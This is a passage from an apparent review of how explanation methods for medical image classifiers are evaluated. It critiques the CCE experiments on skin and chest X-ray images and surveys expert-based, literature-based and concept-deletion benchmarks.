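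The classifier was a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, with a new two-layer head trained on a random 80% of the photographs. Its accuracy was 20%, close to what Groh and colleagues had reported. That is far better than guessing among the 114 conditions, which would be right less than 1% of the time.

Eight clinical concepts were added to CCE's 168 everyday ones: dark skin, skin hair, zoom, brightness, contrast and three kinds of blur. Each was learned from 25 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, except for skin hair, which had 10 pairs. The blur, brightness and contrast examples were photographs altered by software, and the zoom examples were photographs cropped to a quarter of their original height and width. The dark-skin examples showed skin types 5 and 6 and were paired with photographs of types 1 and 2. The hair examples came from ISIC, a public archive that consists mainly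 of close-ups taken through a dermatologist's magnifier.

The blur CAV deserves more trust than the "dark skin" CAV. A blurred copy differs from its original only in the blur, so there is little else for the CAV to capture. Photographs of two different people differ in much more than skin colour, and the "dark skin" CAV may partly reflect which conditions the 25 dark-skinned patients had. The small number of examples is also a problem, because in an embedding of 512 numbers a flat boundary can separate almost any 50 images perfectly, however they are divided. Only accuracy on held-back images shows whether such a CAV captures a real difference between the two groups, and Abid and colleagues list those accuracies for the everyday concepts but not for the clinical ones.

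Abid and colleagues' main result concerns allergic contact dermatitis, a rash that develops where an allergen touches the skin. The training data contain 259 images of it on light skin, 137 on intermediate skin and 24 on dark skin. CCE ranked dark skin among the three most negative concepts for 23 of the 24 misclassified dark-skin test images, meaning that the classifier would have been more likely to answer correctly if the embedding had contained less "dark skin". They conclude that this reflects bias in the training data.

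The counts give this some support. Dark skin appears in 5.7% of the images of this rash but in 13.5% of all photographs with a skin type label, so the classifier could have learned to treat dark skin as evidence against the diagnosis.

But the counts seem inconsistent. With an 80/20 split, 24 dark-skin images in the training set should mean about six in the test set, not 24 or more. Perhaps 24 is the total for the whole dataset, in which case CCE may have explained some images that the classifier was trained on. The paper doesn't address this.

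The classifier's low accuracy is a bigger problem. Suppose it correctly classifies 20% of light-skinned patients with this rash, its overall average, and almost none of the dark-skinned ones. If the two groups differ only in skin colour, lighter skin would have prevented about 20 of every 100 mistakes on dark-skinned patients, and the other 80 would have happened anyway. CCE attributed 96% of all the mistakes on dark-skinned patients at least partly to dark skin. The classifier may do much better than 20% on light-skinned patients with this rash, but Abid and colleagues don't report that figure.

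### Scarce and missing skin types

Having few training images of a group doesn't always make a classifier worse on that group. In *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024) cleaned Fitzpatrick17k and trained new classifiers on different parts of it. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy for each skin type.

| Skin type in the test | Trained on a random mix | Trained on types 1–2 only | Trained on types 5–6 only |
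|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.7% | – | 7.9% |
| 2 | 21.1% | – | 9.8% |
| 3 | 23.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| 4 | 28.6% | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 32.1% | 12.2% | – |
| 6 | 26.0% | 9.3% | – |

When the training set left out some skin types entirely, accuracy fell as the skin types in the test images got further from those in the training set. Groh and colleagues also found that their model was most accurate on skin types similar to those it had trained on. With the random mix, however, the training set included a little dark skin, and the classifier did better on types 5 and 6 than on types 1 and 2. The photographs of dark skin may show conditions that are easier to classify, so the classifier could still do badly on dark skin with allergic contact dermatitis, but the records alone can't establish that.

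The same dataset would allow a stronger test of CCE. Its 114 conditions differ in how many dark-skin images they have, and researchers could run CCE on the misclassified dark-skin images from every condition. If CCE identifies dark skin as the cause mostly for conditions with few such images, that would suggest it detects the shortage in the training data. If it does so just as often for conditions with many such images, its explanation probably depends on the patient's skin and has little to do with the shortage.

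Abid and colleagues also show individual photographs whose misclassification CCE attributed to blur, too much hair or too little zoom. Experimenters could test the blur explanation by blurring a correctly classified photograph until the classifier gets it wrong, much as they did with the colour of the apples. For skin images, CCE sometimes returns concepts such as "water" or "ashcan". Abid and colleagues think these concepts resemble skin textures that the bank has no name for, and that users can easily discard them. They may be right, but a user who discards every odd-looking concept will be left with a plausible explanation even if it is wrong.

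### X-rays taken from the side

The second test uses the NIH ChestX-ray collection, which contains only frontal views and comes from the US National Institutes of Health's hospital in Bethesda. Abid and colleagues used a network trained on these images to detect a collapsed lung. *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-hospital study that the network came from. The network's mean AUC was 0.903 on NIH images but 0.779 on CheXpert, Stanford Health Care's collection, which also includes side (lateral) views.

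Abid and colleagues used 100 pairs of images to learn concepts for the lateral view, one type of frontal view, an enlarged heart, a partly collapsed lung, gender and age under 24. They then randomly picked 150 lateral views that the network had misclassified. In all 150, CCE gave "lateral view" the most negative weight, which makes it the top-ranked concept to remove.

A program that always printed "lateral view" would also score 150 out of 150, because all the test images share the property that counts as the right answer. The score therefore can't distinguish a good explanation from a fixed one. The skin test has the same flaw, since always answering "dark skin" would score 24 out of 24, one more than CCE. The control model guarded against this in the animal tests, but Abid and colleagues report no control model or comparison images for either clinical test.

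CCE does use the image, but the result is less impressive because CCE can remove only concepts that its linear classifiers detect. In a lateral view of an older patient with a normal-sized heart and no partial collapse, "lateral view" and perhaps gender may be the only concepts it can remove. If the six X-ray concepts made up the whole bank, CCE often had almost no other concepts to choose from.

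As in the animal tests, the 150 mistakes may amount to much less than 150 separate pieces of evidence. If CCE again edited the layer just before the output, removing "lateral view" moves the network's score for a collapsed lung in the same direction for every image. That can correct missed collapsed lungs if the score rises, or false alarms if it falls, but not both. In that case, all 150 mistakes were of one kind, and CCE found the same property of the network 150 times. The paper doesn't report how many of the mistakes were missed cases and how many were false alarms.

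### The missing comparison

A fairer score would subtract how often the method gives the same answer where that answer should be less common:

$$D = P(\text{names lateral view} \mid \text{affected images}) - P(\text{names lateral view} \mid \text{comparison images}).$$

A method that always gives the same answer gets $D = 0$ with any comparison images. The choice of comparison images still matters, because a method that only recognises the view could do well with some of them. The table shows how often three hypothetical methods would name the lateral view. Abid and colleagues ran only the test in the first row.

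| Images and network | Fixed answer | Recognises the view | Detects the training gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral-view mistakes, NIH network | Always | Always | Usually |
| Frontal-view mistakes, NIH network | Always | Never | Rarely |
| Correctly classified lateral views, NIH network | Always | Always | Less often |
| Lateral-view mistakes, network trained with lateral views | Always | Always | Rarely |

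The frontal mistakes would be the easiest to add, but CCE's bounds would let it pass that test almost automatically.

Correctly classified lateral views are more informative. CCE would have little to correct in most of them, so one could use the correct predictions with the lowest confidence. If removing "lateral view" improves these predictions as much as it improves the misclassified ones, the view may lower the network's score on all of these images, but something else must explain why the network misclassified only some of them.

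The last row matters most. Experimenters could train two networks on Stanford images, one with lateral views and one without, and run CCE on lateral images that *both* misclassify. Each network would need its own CAVs, because the embeddings would differ. If CCE still attributed the mistakes to the view for the network trained on many lateral views, a lack of such training images couldn't be the reason. Where a patient has a frontal and a lateral X-ray from the same visit, experimenters could also check whether the NIH network classifies the frontal one correctly. This paired check would be better evidence about a single mistake than any of the other comparisons.

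Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, used this kind of design for a different shortcut. They trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs on frontal CheXpert images, 95% of which followed the same link between disease and patient sex. Its AUC was 0.985 on held-out images with the same link, 0.805 on images with no link and 0.458, worse than guessing, on images with the link reversed. When they balanced the training set by repeating images of the rare combinations, the last two figures rose to 0.900 and 0.798. They didn't test explanations, but the results are strong evidence that the link caused many of the errors. Researchers could run an explanation method on both networks, and its explanations should change with the training data.

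### Two readings of the same gap

The records of the NIH and Stanford collections differ in more than the view, so the drop in AUC could have several causes. Wu and colleagues attribute the differences between hospitals to patient demographics and don't mention lateral views. They trained one network at each of three hospitals and tested all three on patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The gap in AUC between white and Black patients was 0.024 for the network trained there, but 0.043 and 0.109 for the other two.

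James Zou is an author of both papers. Their explanations don't have to conflict, because Abid and colleagues looked only at lateral views, while Wu and colleagues were explaining the overall drop. Abid and colleagues don't say whether the 0.779 includes lateral views. If it covers only frontal images, the missing view can't explain any of the fall from 0.903. CCE could not have fully supported the demographic explanation either, because the concepts listed for the test include gender and youth but not race.

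### How the records go wrong

Skin type labels depend on someone's judgement of a photograph. *CIRCLe* says that the annotators for Fitzpatrick17k were not dermatologists. According to *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022), two to five annotators from the data-labelling company Scale AI had to reach a consensus on each image. Using non-dermatologists may matter less than it seems, because *Towards transparency in dermatology image datasets with skin tone annotations* found that three dermatologists agreed with crowd workers about as well as they agreed with each other. The dermatologists agreed much less with an algorithm that estimated skin type from the colour of the image.

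Many skin type labels in Fitzpatrick17k are inconsistent. Abhishek and colleagues found 1,425 pairs of nearly identical images in the dataset, and a reviewer confirmed 1,402 of them as duplicates. The two images had different skin type labels in 803 of the 1,425 pairs, and the labels were more than one step apart in 199. In at least one case, the same photograph appeared as both type 1 and type 5. A few errors like that would matter when a condition has only 24 dark-skin images. Duplicates also make it harder to tell what the training set lacked, because a random split can put one copy of a photograph in the training set and the other in the test set.

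The diagnoses are also uncertain, because they come from the atlases and were not confirmed by a biopsy or other test. Two dermatologists checked 504 images for the dataset's creators and judged 69.0% to be clearly diagnostic of the labelled condition and 3.4% to be mislabelled. If those rates applied to the 24 misclassified images, about seven would not clearly show allergic contact dermatitis. The best explanation for those errors might be that the photographs don't show enough to identify the condition.

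The NIH collection, like MIMIC-CXR, takes its diagnoses from radiologists' reports. Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018), in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, note that its labels don't record how far a lung has collapsed. The labels therefore don't distinguish a network that misses a sliver of air from one that misses a complete collapse.

Report-based labels cause a problem for lateral views. A radiologist often writes one report for an examination that includes both a frontal and a lateral X-ray, and both images get the same label. If a collapsed lung is visible only from the front, the lateral image is still labeled positive, and a network that classifies it as negative is counted as wrong. CCE would attribute the error to the lateral view, which is in a sense correct, but training on more lateral views wouldn't help.

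### Chest drains and other hidden subgroups

Some causes of error are missing from the data records. A list of diagnoses doesn't include whether a patient with a collapsed lung already has a chest drain, and a high average detection rate can hide poor detection in patients without one. Suppose a test set has 100 patients with collapsed lungs, 80 of whom have drains. A network that detects 95% of the cases with drains and half of the others finds 86 in total, but it misses 10 of the 20 patients without a drain, who are the ones most likely to need the diagnosis.

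The opposite error also occurs. Radiology Business' *AI triages pneumothorax patients with differentiated diagnoses* describes a study of a commercial detector trained on more than 750,000 chest X-rays. In some scenarios, the detector correctly cleared fewer than 80% of patients without a collapsed lung. Hillis and colleagues, who ran the study, suspect that it relied on other findings that accompany the condition and therefore flagged patients whose lung had already recovered. A chest drain would be an obvious example. The detector's vendor helped to design and fund the study.

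Drains would make a better test of explanations than lateral views because the right answer varies with the image. For a network that relies on drains, the answers should look like this:

| Mistake | Drain in the image | No drain in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Missed collapsed lung | Something else | Add a drain |
| False alarm | Remove the drain | Something else |

A method that always gives the same answer would fail most of this test. CCE's bounds would still help it somewhat, so a second network that doesn't rely on drains would remain necessary. Someone would also have to check the images for drains, because the label "support devices" is too broad.

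Recent work tries to find such groups without a list of suspects. Liu and colleagues, who based their planted defects partly on a 2020 paper by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues about "hidden stratification", point out that hospitals often lack the metadata for subgroup checks and that checks on predefined groups miss errors elsewhere. To score a candidate word, they measure how well it matches the images in an error slice and subtract how well it matches correctly classified images of the same class:

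$$r_{\text{attr}} = \text{sim}(\text{attr}, S_{\text{err}}) - \text{sim}(\text{attr}, S_{\text{ref}}).$$

The score compares misclassified images with correctly classified ones, which is one of the comparisons missing from the CCE tests. If both groups matched "lateral" equally well, the word would score zero.

Some cues may be missing from every record because nobody has thought to describe them. Defresne, Coutier and colleagues, in *Interpretable AI for Dermoscopy Images of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, trained a skin classifier on images in which a box hid the entire lesion. It chose the correct class out of ten 35% of the time, compared with 17.8% for guessing according to how common each class was. The team concludes that the dataset contains spurious correlations. Some of the information may be legitimate, since the surrounding skin can reflect a patient's age or the part of the body, but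 the experiment doesn't show what the classifier used.

For commercial products, outsiders often can't consult the records. Wu and colleagues reviewed 130 medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2015 and 2020. Only 17 of the device studies mentioned performance for demographic subgroups such as gender and race, and the published reports for 59 devices didn't give the number of patients or images in the evaluation.

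## Experts and medical literature as the standard

Hospital records rarely mention every plaster, ruler or patch of hair that appears in an image. Clinicians can recognise these things and know which ones matter for the diagnosis. Several studies therefore use expert knowledge as the ground truth for explanations, either by asking clinicians or by consulting the medical literature.

### Approval by two clinicians

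Abid and colleagues consulted a cardiologist and a dermatologist. The dermatologist found CCE's explanations of the classifier's mistakes on skin images plausible. For mistakes that CCE attributed to too much hair, the paper also cites a survey of automated melanoma detection as evidence that hair can make classifiers less accurate.

The cardiologist's input concerned the side-view X-rays, where CCE identified the view as the cause of the mistake every time. The paper calls this consistent with the cardiologist's expectation that a network may fail on a view missing from its training data. That expectation is reasonable, but it is more about machine learning than medicine and doesn't require medical expertise.

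The paper doesn't report how many explanations the two clinicians saw or whether they rejected any, and it describes no blinding. It also doesn't mention decoys, such as an explanation taken from a different patient's image. Without decoys, readers can't tell whether the clinicians would have approved a wrong explanation just as readily.

Abid and colleagues expect users to discard odd answers such as "ashcan", and doing so also makes approval easier to get. The bank for the skin test held 176 concepts. Suppose a dermatologist would accept 20 of them as reasons for a mistake. If a method named three concepts at random, without using the image, about 31% of its explanations would contain at least one acceptable concept.

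### Artefacts found with the network's help

Clinicians are more reliable when they only have to say what an image contains. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) have people do this to label artefacts, which are features unrelated to the disease, such as rulers. Checking tens of thousands of images by hand would take too long, so they use the network to select images for people to review.

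They begin with images of one class, such as melanoma, and calculate how much each neuron in a chosen layer contributed to each prediction. Images with similar patterns of contributions form groups, and people inspect the unusual groups. One such group might consist of melanomas photographed next to a ruler. These images then serve as examples for fitting a CAV, $h$, and every other image $x$ gets the score

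$$s(x) = h \cdot a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is its embedding. People check the highest-scoring images, correct the labels, refit the CAV and repeat the process until the labels stop changing.

People have to inspect the groups because unusual behaviour isn't always a fault. For example, a network may have a medically valid way of recognising a rare form of a disease. Pahde and colleagues recommend that model developers and medical experts inspect the groups together, but they don't say who inspected the images in their own experiments or whether those people were blinded.

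The approach was tested on four datasets. ISIC2019 has 25,331 skin images from the ISIC archive, in eight classes of benign and malignant lesions. HyperKvasir has 10,662 images from inside the digestive tract, divided for the test into "disease" and "no disease". The other two datasets were 28,878 chest X-rays from CheXpert and 21,837 electrocardiograms from PTB-XL. One artefact was inserted into a single class of each dataset, and the three image datasets also contain real artefacts.

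The table shows how well the scores detected six of the artefacts in test images, using the third of four layer blocks in a ResNet50. Average precision is high when images with the artefact fill the top of the ranking, so it is a good guide to how many images without the artefact people would have to check.

| Artefact | Origin | Where it occurs | AUC, CAV | Average precision, CAV | Average precision, best single neuron |
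|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster | Real | Benign moles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ruler | Real | Several skin classes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Pacemaker | Real | Mainly enlarged hearts | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Black circle, as in a microscope | Inserted | 20% of melanomas | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Timestamp | Inserted | 10% of "disease" images | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Extra brightness | Inserted | 10% of enlarged hearts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

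The labels for plasters and rulers came from one earlier research team and those for pacemakers from another. For the inserted artefacts, the experimenters knew which images they had changed. The earlier labels were incomplete, because among the images not labelled as having a ruler or a pacemaker, some of those the CAVs scored highest did contain one.

The results depend heavily on the layer. For pacemakers, the average precision of the CAV was 0.16 in an early layer of another network, VGG16, and 0.87 in a later one. CAVs usually outperformed single neurons, but one neuron in the last block of the ResNet50 detected pacemakers with an average precision of 0.95, higher than any CAV in the study.

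This dependence makes the labels risky to use as ground truth for evaluating methods like CCE. If the network barely registers an artefact, the images that contain it get low scores and nobody checks them. The labels will then mostly cover artefacts that CAVs can detect, and a method built on CAVs will look better than it should. Inspecting some randomly chosen images as well would show how many artefacts the ranking misses.

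Good detection also shows only that the network encodes an artefact such as a ruler, which may have little effect on its predictions. Pahde and colleagues tested reliance on the inserted artefacts directly by adding each one to every test image. Adding the black circle reduced the ResNet50's accuracy on skin lesions from 87% to 28%. After further training with a penalty on sensitivity to the circle's CAV, accuracy on images with the circle rose to 76%, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 86%. This is good evidence that the network relied on the circle and that the CAV captured much of that reliance.

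They report no such accuracy test for the real artefacts. A classifier might take a plaster as a sign of a harmless mole and miss a melanoma next to one. But all the labelled plasters in the dataset are in images of benign moles, so nobody can test for that mistake, or score an explanation method on it, without adding a plaster to a melanoma image.

### Dermatologists who compare altered images

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues had dermatologists describe changes that altered a classifier's output. They audited five classifiers on telling melanomas from harmless lesions that resemble them. The classifiers were two smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), two academic systems (DeepDerm and ModelDerm), and an imitation of the winner of a 2020 competition.

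For each classifier $f$, they trained a generator $G$ that takes an image $x$ and a target output $t$ and returns an altered image. Training pushes the generator to meet three conditions. The altered image must look like a real photograph, the classifier's output for it must be close to the target,

$$f(G(x,t)) \approx t,$$

and passing the altered image through the generator again, with the original output as the target, must roughly restore the original image. The last condition discourages needless changes. From each original, the generator made one version that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant.

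An earlier version of this technique could mislead readers. It compared each altered image with real images that had received the same prediction, which encouraged the generator to copy whatever those images had in common. If images classified as malignant often contained rulers, the generator might add a ruler even if rulers had no effect on the classifier's output. DeGrave and colleagues compared altered images with real images regardless of their predictions, which removes that incentive.

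The study used 20,260 magnified images from ISIC and 889 ordinary photographs from Fitzpatrick17k. Laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed the diagnosis for 13,072 (65%) of the ISIC images. This makes ISIC's diagnoses more reliable than Fitzpatrick17k's, but ISIC's patients are mostly light-skinned.

Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, compared the benign and malignant versions of 100 ISIC images and 92 Fitzpatrick17k images. Each image had a separate pair for each of the five classifiers, making 960 pairs in all. The dermatologists didn't know which version the classifier had called malignant, and they saw pairs from different classifiers in random order. For each pair, they said which version looked more like a melanoma and listed the differences.

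Each dermatologist described the first 100 pairs in free text. The team then turned these descriptions into a menu, but the dermatologists could still add new terms. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would take one dermatologist about 24 hours.

Darker pigmentation in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. It usually pushed the prediction towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks, the number of colours, or a blue-white veil over the lesion. Other differences lay in the surrounding skin:

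| Difference | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|
| More hair | Usually towards benign in ISIC images, sometimes towards malignant in ordinary photographs |
| Brown spots | Towards benign or malignant, depending on the classifier |
| More visible skin grooves | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |
| Pinker skin | Towards benign or malignant, depending on the classifier |
| Darker skin | Towards malignant in ordinary photographs |

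DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature establishing that dermatologists commonly use these features of the surrounding skin as signs. A panel asked to list likely causes of error might have left out skin grooves and a pink tint, which the generator revealed without anyone suggesting them first.

Concept descriptions need medical knowledge. For example, Pahde and colleagues list a bluish tint among the artefacts that their network used to recognise melanoma, but a blue-white veil is a known sign of the disease. A concept called "blueness" would cover both, so someone who knows what a veil looks like has to separate them.

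The paper also measures how often each dermatologist and classifier agreed on which version looked more malignant, using Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. If two judges agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. ModelDerm had negative values on ISIC images, so it agreed with the dermatologists less often than chance would predict. Scanoma agreed with them best on both kinds of images, although other classifiers were more accurate. Thinking like a dermatologist and getting the diagnosis right are evidently separate achievements.

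The dermatologists' readings still leave some doubt about individual features, because a generator can change several at once. If the malignant version has both a darker lesion and pinker skin, the pair doesn't show how much each change affected the prediction. Darker surrounding skin could also mean either a darker skin tone or dimmer light, and DeGrave and colleagues say their method can't separate the two. How often dermatologists note a feature also doesn't measure its effect, since they may overlook a faint change that moves the prediction a lot.

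To test one feature separately, DeGrave and colleagues digitally shifted the colour of all 20,260 ISIC images and ran the classifiers again. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as expected from the readings. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, which ranges from 0 to 1. They chose colour because no available technique could reliably change most of the other features, such as pigment networks, without altering something else.

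The systematic readings describe the classifiers' general behaviour, but the paper also uses altered images to explain three mistakes. In one, Scanoma called a benign lesion malignant partly because of its dark pigment and irregular network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have sent it for a biopsy too. In another, ModelDerm missed a melanoma, and the altered version it called malignant had lighter pigment, more redness and less hair. A dermatologist who saw only the original would be unlikely to suggest that the lesion was too dark for ModelDerm to recognise as a melanoma.

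### When readers agree

Han, Žigutytė and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-Based Radiologic Image Interpretation Using Generative Pretraining*, measured agreement among readers. Their network, DiffChest, classifies and generates chest X-rays. They trained it on 515,704 images from 194,956 patients in the United States and Europe.

To explain a diagnosis, DiffChest starts from the embedding $z$ of an X-ray and moves it in the direction that makes the chosen diagnosis $y$ more likely:

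$$z^* = z - \epsilon\,\nabla_z \mathcal{L}(h(z), y).$$

Here $h$ is the classifier's last layer, $\mathcal{L}$ is its error for that diagnosis and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. The network then generates an X-ray from $z^*$. When Han and colleagues started from X-rays without the disease, the generated images sometimes gained tubes, catheters or the wires that surgeons use to close the breastbone, as well as signs of disease.

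A radiologist with twelve years of experience examined the generated images for such confounders, meaning features that accompany a disease and could mislead a classifier. Three radiologists then looked for those confounders in real X-rays, checking 303 for signs of treatment and 159 for signs of related illness. They were therefore looking for confounders that DiffChest had helped to identify, and the paper's account of the results doesn't mention blinding. The table gives some of the results for signs of treatment. Fleiss' kappa is a version of the same statistic for more than two readers.

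| Diagnosis | X-rays | Share with a sign of treatment | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart insufficiency | 30 | 82.2% | 0.73 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 30 | 42.2% | 0.97 |
| Collapsed lung | 30 | 16.7% | 1.00 |
| Enlarged heart | 30 | 13.3% | 0.93 |

Agreement was much lower for signs of related illness, with kappa ranging from 0.36 to 0.77 in the five groups of 30 X-rays. Tubes and wires are easy to see, but a sign such as lung congestion takes more interpretation. Low agreement also limits what a benchmark can measure. If radiologists often disagree about whether an X-ray shows congestion, a method that names it may be marked right or wrong depending on which radiologist supplied the answer.

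High agreement shows that the three radiologists could reliably see the tube. It doesn't show that DiffChest used the tube, because they would have given the same answers about the same X-rays if the classifier had ignored tubes completely. The evidence about the classifier comes from the generated images, and even there the tube may have appeared because tubes and collapsed lungs have similar directions in the embedding.

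Han and colleagues conclude that the real X-rays prove DiffChest can identify confounders in the data. That would be more convincing if they also counted how often the confounders appear in patients without the disease. A classifier can gain a lot from looking for tubes if 17% of patients with a collapsed lung have one and only 2% of other patients do, but a tube doesn't help predict the diagnosis if the rate is 17% in both groups. The reported rates cover only X-rays with the diagnosis, so they can't distinguish these cases.

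### Textbook descriptions as an answer key

When a disease has a well-established appearance, published medical literature can replace the expert panel. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) use this approach for microscope slides of tissue in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*. Their benchmark, MorphoRecoveryBench, has seven tasks covering six organs. In each task, a classifier must separate two classes of slides. Eleven of the classes have a reference description, taken from the literature and curated by pathologists.

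Their explanation method, SCOPE, has a bank of 989 terms drawn from the captions of educational pathology videos. A classifier first combines the many small parts of a slide into one embedding $z$. SCOPE then expresses that embedding as a sum of a few concept directions $c_i$ with weights $w_i$, plus a remainder $r$. The classifier's last step is linear with weights $v$, so its score, apart from a constant, splits in the same way:

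$$v \cdot z = \sum_i w_i\,(v \cdot c_i) + v \cdot r.$$

Each term in the sum is one concept's contribution. SCOPE combines these contributions over many slides, and a language model turns the result into a short description of the class. For oligodendroglioma, a brain tumour, both this description and the reference included round, uniform cells with clear halos around the nuclei.

The F1 score combines the share of the explanation's statements that are correct with the share of the reference that the explanation recovers. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average over the eleven classes.

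| How the method selects concepts | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.09 |
| By similarity to each part of the slide | 0.11 |
| The 25 most similar concepts for each part | 0.31 |
| As a sum of a few concepts for each part | 0.47 |
| As a sum of a few concepts for the whole slide (SCOPE) | 0.50 |

A language model scored the explanations, a pathologist reviewed a subset, and their scores had a correlation of 0.87. The random baseline is useful because a language model could describe a well-known tumour from memory. Descriptions based on random concepts scored only 0.09, so most of SCOPE's score must come from the concepts it selected.

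MorphoRecoveryBench tests explanations of whole classes, not of mistakes. A textbook can describe what an oligodendroglioma looks like, but it can't explain why a particular classifier missed one on a particular slide. SCOPE can therefore explain the class correctly without helping to explain that mistake.

Even for classes, the reference describes the disease, not how the classifier tells the classes apart. Suppose a classifier separates two types of tumour by the shade of the dye because the samples came from different laboratories. An explanation that correctly named the dye would score zero, while one that wrongly named the halos listed in the reference would score well.

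A similar problem may have affected the similarity method, which scored barely above random. The classifier in that design predicts from the concept values, so changing how concepts are selected also changes the classifier. Lazard and colleagues suggest that the similarity method activates many unrelated concepts, which the classifier can use instead of the correct ones. If so, some of the low-scoring explanations may have accurately described a classifier that had learned to rely on the wrong concepts.

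The same rule would have counted the DeGrave audit's findings about pink skin and skin grooves as errors, because the literature doesn't treat these features as signs of melanoma. A low score against a textbook can therefore mean that either the explanation or the classifier is bad, and the two problems need different fixes.

### Whether the hair mattered

A dermatologist's explanation of a classifier's mistake depends only on the photograph, but the correct explanation also depends on the classifier. Suppose hair partly covers a melanoma that several classifiers call benign. A dermatologist can truthfully say that the hair hides the border and makes the lesion hard to read, but she would say this whichever classifier made the mistake.

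One classifier may have missed a hairy melanoma because hair hid the border. Another may treat hair as a sign of a benign lesion, as several did on ISIC images in DeGrave's audit. A third may ignore hair and respond to a pink tint. The explanation "too much hair" is wrong for the third classifier. For the first two, it names the right feature but doesn't say how the hair misled them. This matters because the classifier that treats hair as a benign sign probably needs more hairy melanomas in its training data.

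Experimenters can find out more by altering the photograph and running the classifier again. They could digitally remove the hair, add similar hair to bare skin beside the lesion, and retouch an equal amount of bare skin to see whether the editing itself has an effect. The table gives made-up melanoma probabilities for four classifiers. A classifier's answer is right if the probability is at least 0.50.

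| Classifier | Original | Hair removed | Hair added beside the lesion | Bare skin retouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't detect the covered border | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Treats hair as a benign sign | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Ignores hair | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reacts to any retouching | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The dermatologist would give the same explanation in every row, but the altered images distinguish the four classifiers. Experts are still needed to identify hair as a possible cause of the mistakes and to check that removing it left the lesion unchanged.

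DeGrave's colour test is a real example of such an experiment, though its results are average changes over the whole collection. To study individual mistakes with the same images, researchers could restore a normal colour to the misclassified ones that have an unusual tint and count how many predictions become correct. They would have to choose the normal colour in advance, because some colour shift would probably correct almost any mistake near the decision boundary.

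Some causes are harder to test in this way. To remove hair from an image, the software has to invent the skin underneath, and if it paints in a dark, irregular border, the classifier may recognise the melanoma because of that border. Causes can also combine. If hair and a pink tint each lower the probability of melanoma by 0.15, and the original probability is 0.30, removing either one gives 0.45 and the classifier still gets the image wrong, while removing both gives 0.60 and corrects the mistake. Experimenters who test only one change at a time would wrongly rule out both the hair and the tint.

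## Scores that need no known cause

Most classifiers in use have no planted tag, and their training records may not reveal a gap. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) acknowledge in *CE-FAM* that, as a result, nobody knows how much each concept contributes to an ordinary network's prediction. They could score how well their method locates concepts in a picture, because people have outlined many objects and parts by hand, but they judged its estimates of contributions only from examples.

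In one example, a ResNet50 mistook an indigo bunting for a goldfinch, and the explanation method gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to the correct class. When the yellow regions were masked, the network classified the bird correctly. This is fairly good evidence that yellow caused this one mistake, and masking equally large regions elsewhere in the picture for comparison would make it stronger.

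To score explanations for many pictures without knowing what caused each mistake, researchers either change concepts inside the network and measure the effect on the class score, or use a language model to grade the explanations.

### Deleting concepts in order

If an explanation ranks snow above ears, removing snow should lower the class score more than removing ears. Concept deletion tests this by removing concepts one at a time, from the highest ranked down, and running the rest of the network after each removal. A good ranking makes the score fall early, so a smaller area under the score curve is better.

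Suppose a network's score for "dog" is 10. Snow contributes 5, fur 3 and ears 1, and the last point is a constant. Two methods rank the concepts differently:

| Ranking | Start | One removed | Two removed | Three removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, fur, ears | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4.17 |
| Fur, ears, snow | 10 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 6.17 |

Each removal takes up a third of the horizontal axis, so the first area is

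$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{10+5}{2}+\frac{5+2}{2}+\frac{2+1}{2}\right) = 4.17 .$$

The second ranking probably looks more sensible to a reader, but the first scores higher, and calculating the scores doesn't require knowing beforehand that the network relies on snow.

Insertion starts with every concept removed and adds them back in the order that deletion removes them, so a larger area is better. The areas here are 6.83 and 4.83. When contributions add up, as in this example, the deletion and insertion areas have the same sum for every ranking (11 here), so insertion provides no new information. The tests can disagree when concepts interact. If either snow or ice alone keeps the score high, deleting snow first has no effect, but inserting snow first raises the score immediately.

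Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used deletion to test FaCT, a classifier whose concepts are part of the calculation. At a chosen layer, a sparse autoencoder replaces the embedding at each image position with a combination of at most 32 concepts from a set of 8,192 or 16,384. The later layers use only these concepts and are designed so that each class score exactly equals the sum of the concepts' contributions. This lowers accuracy on ImageNet by less than three points.

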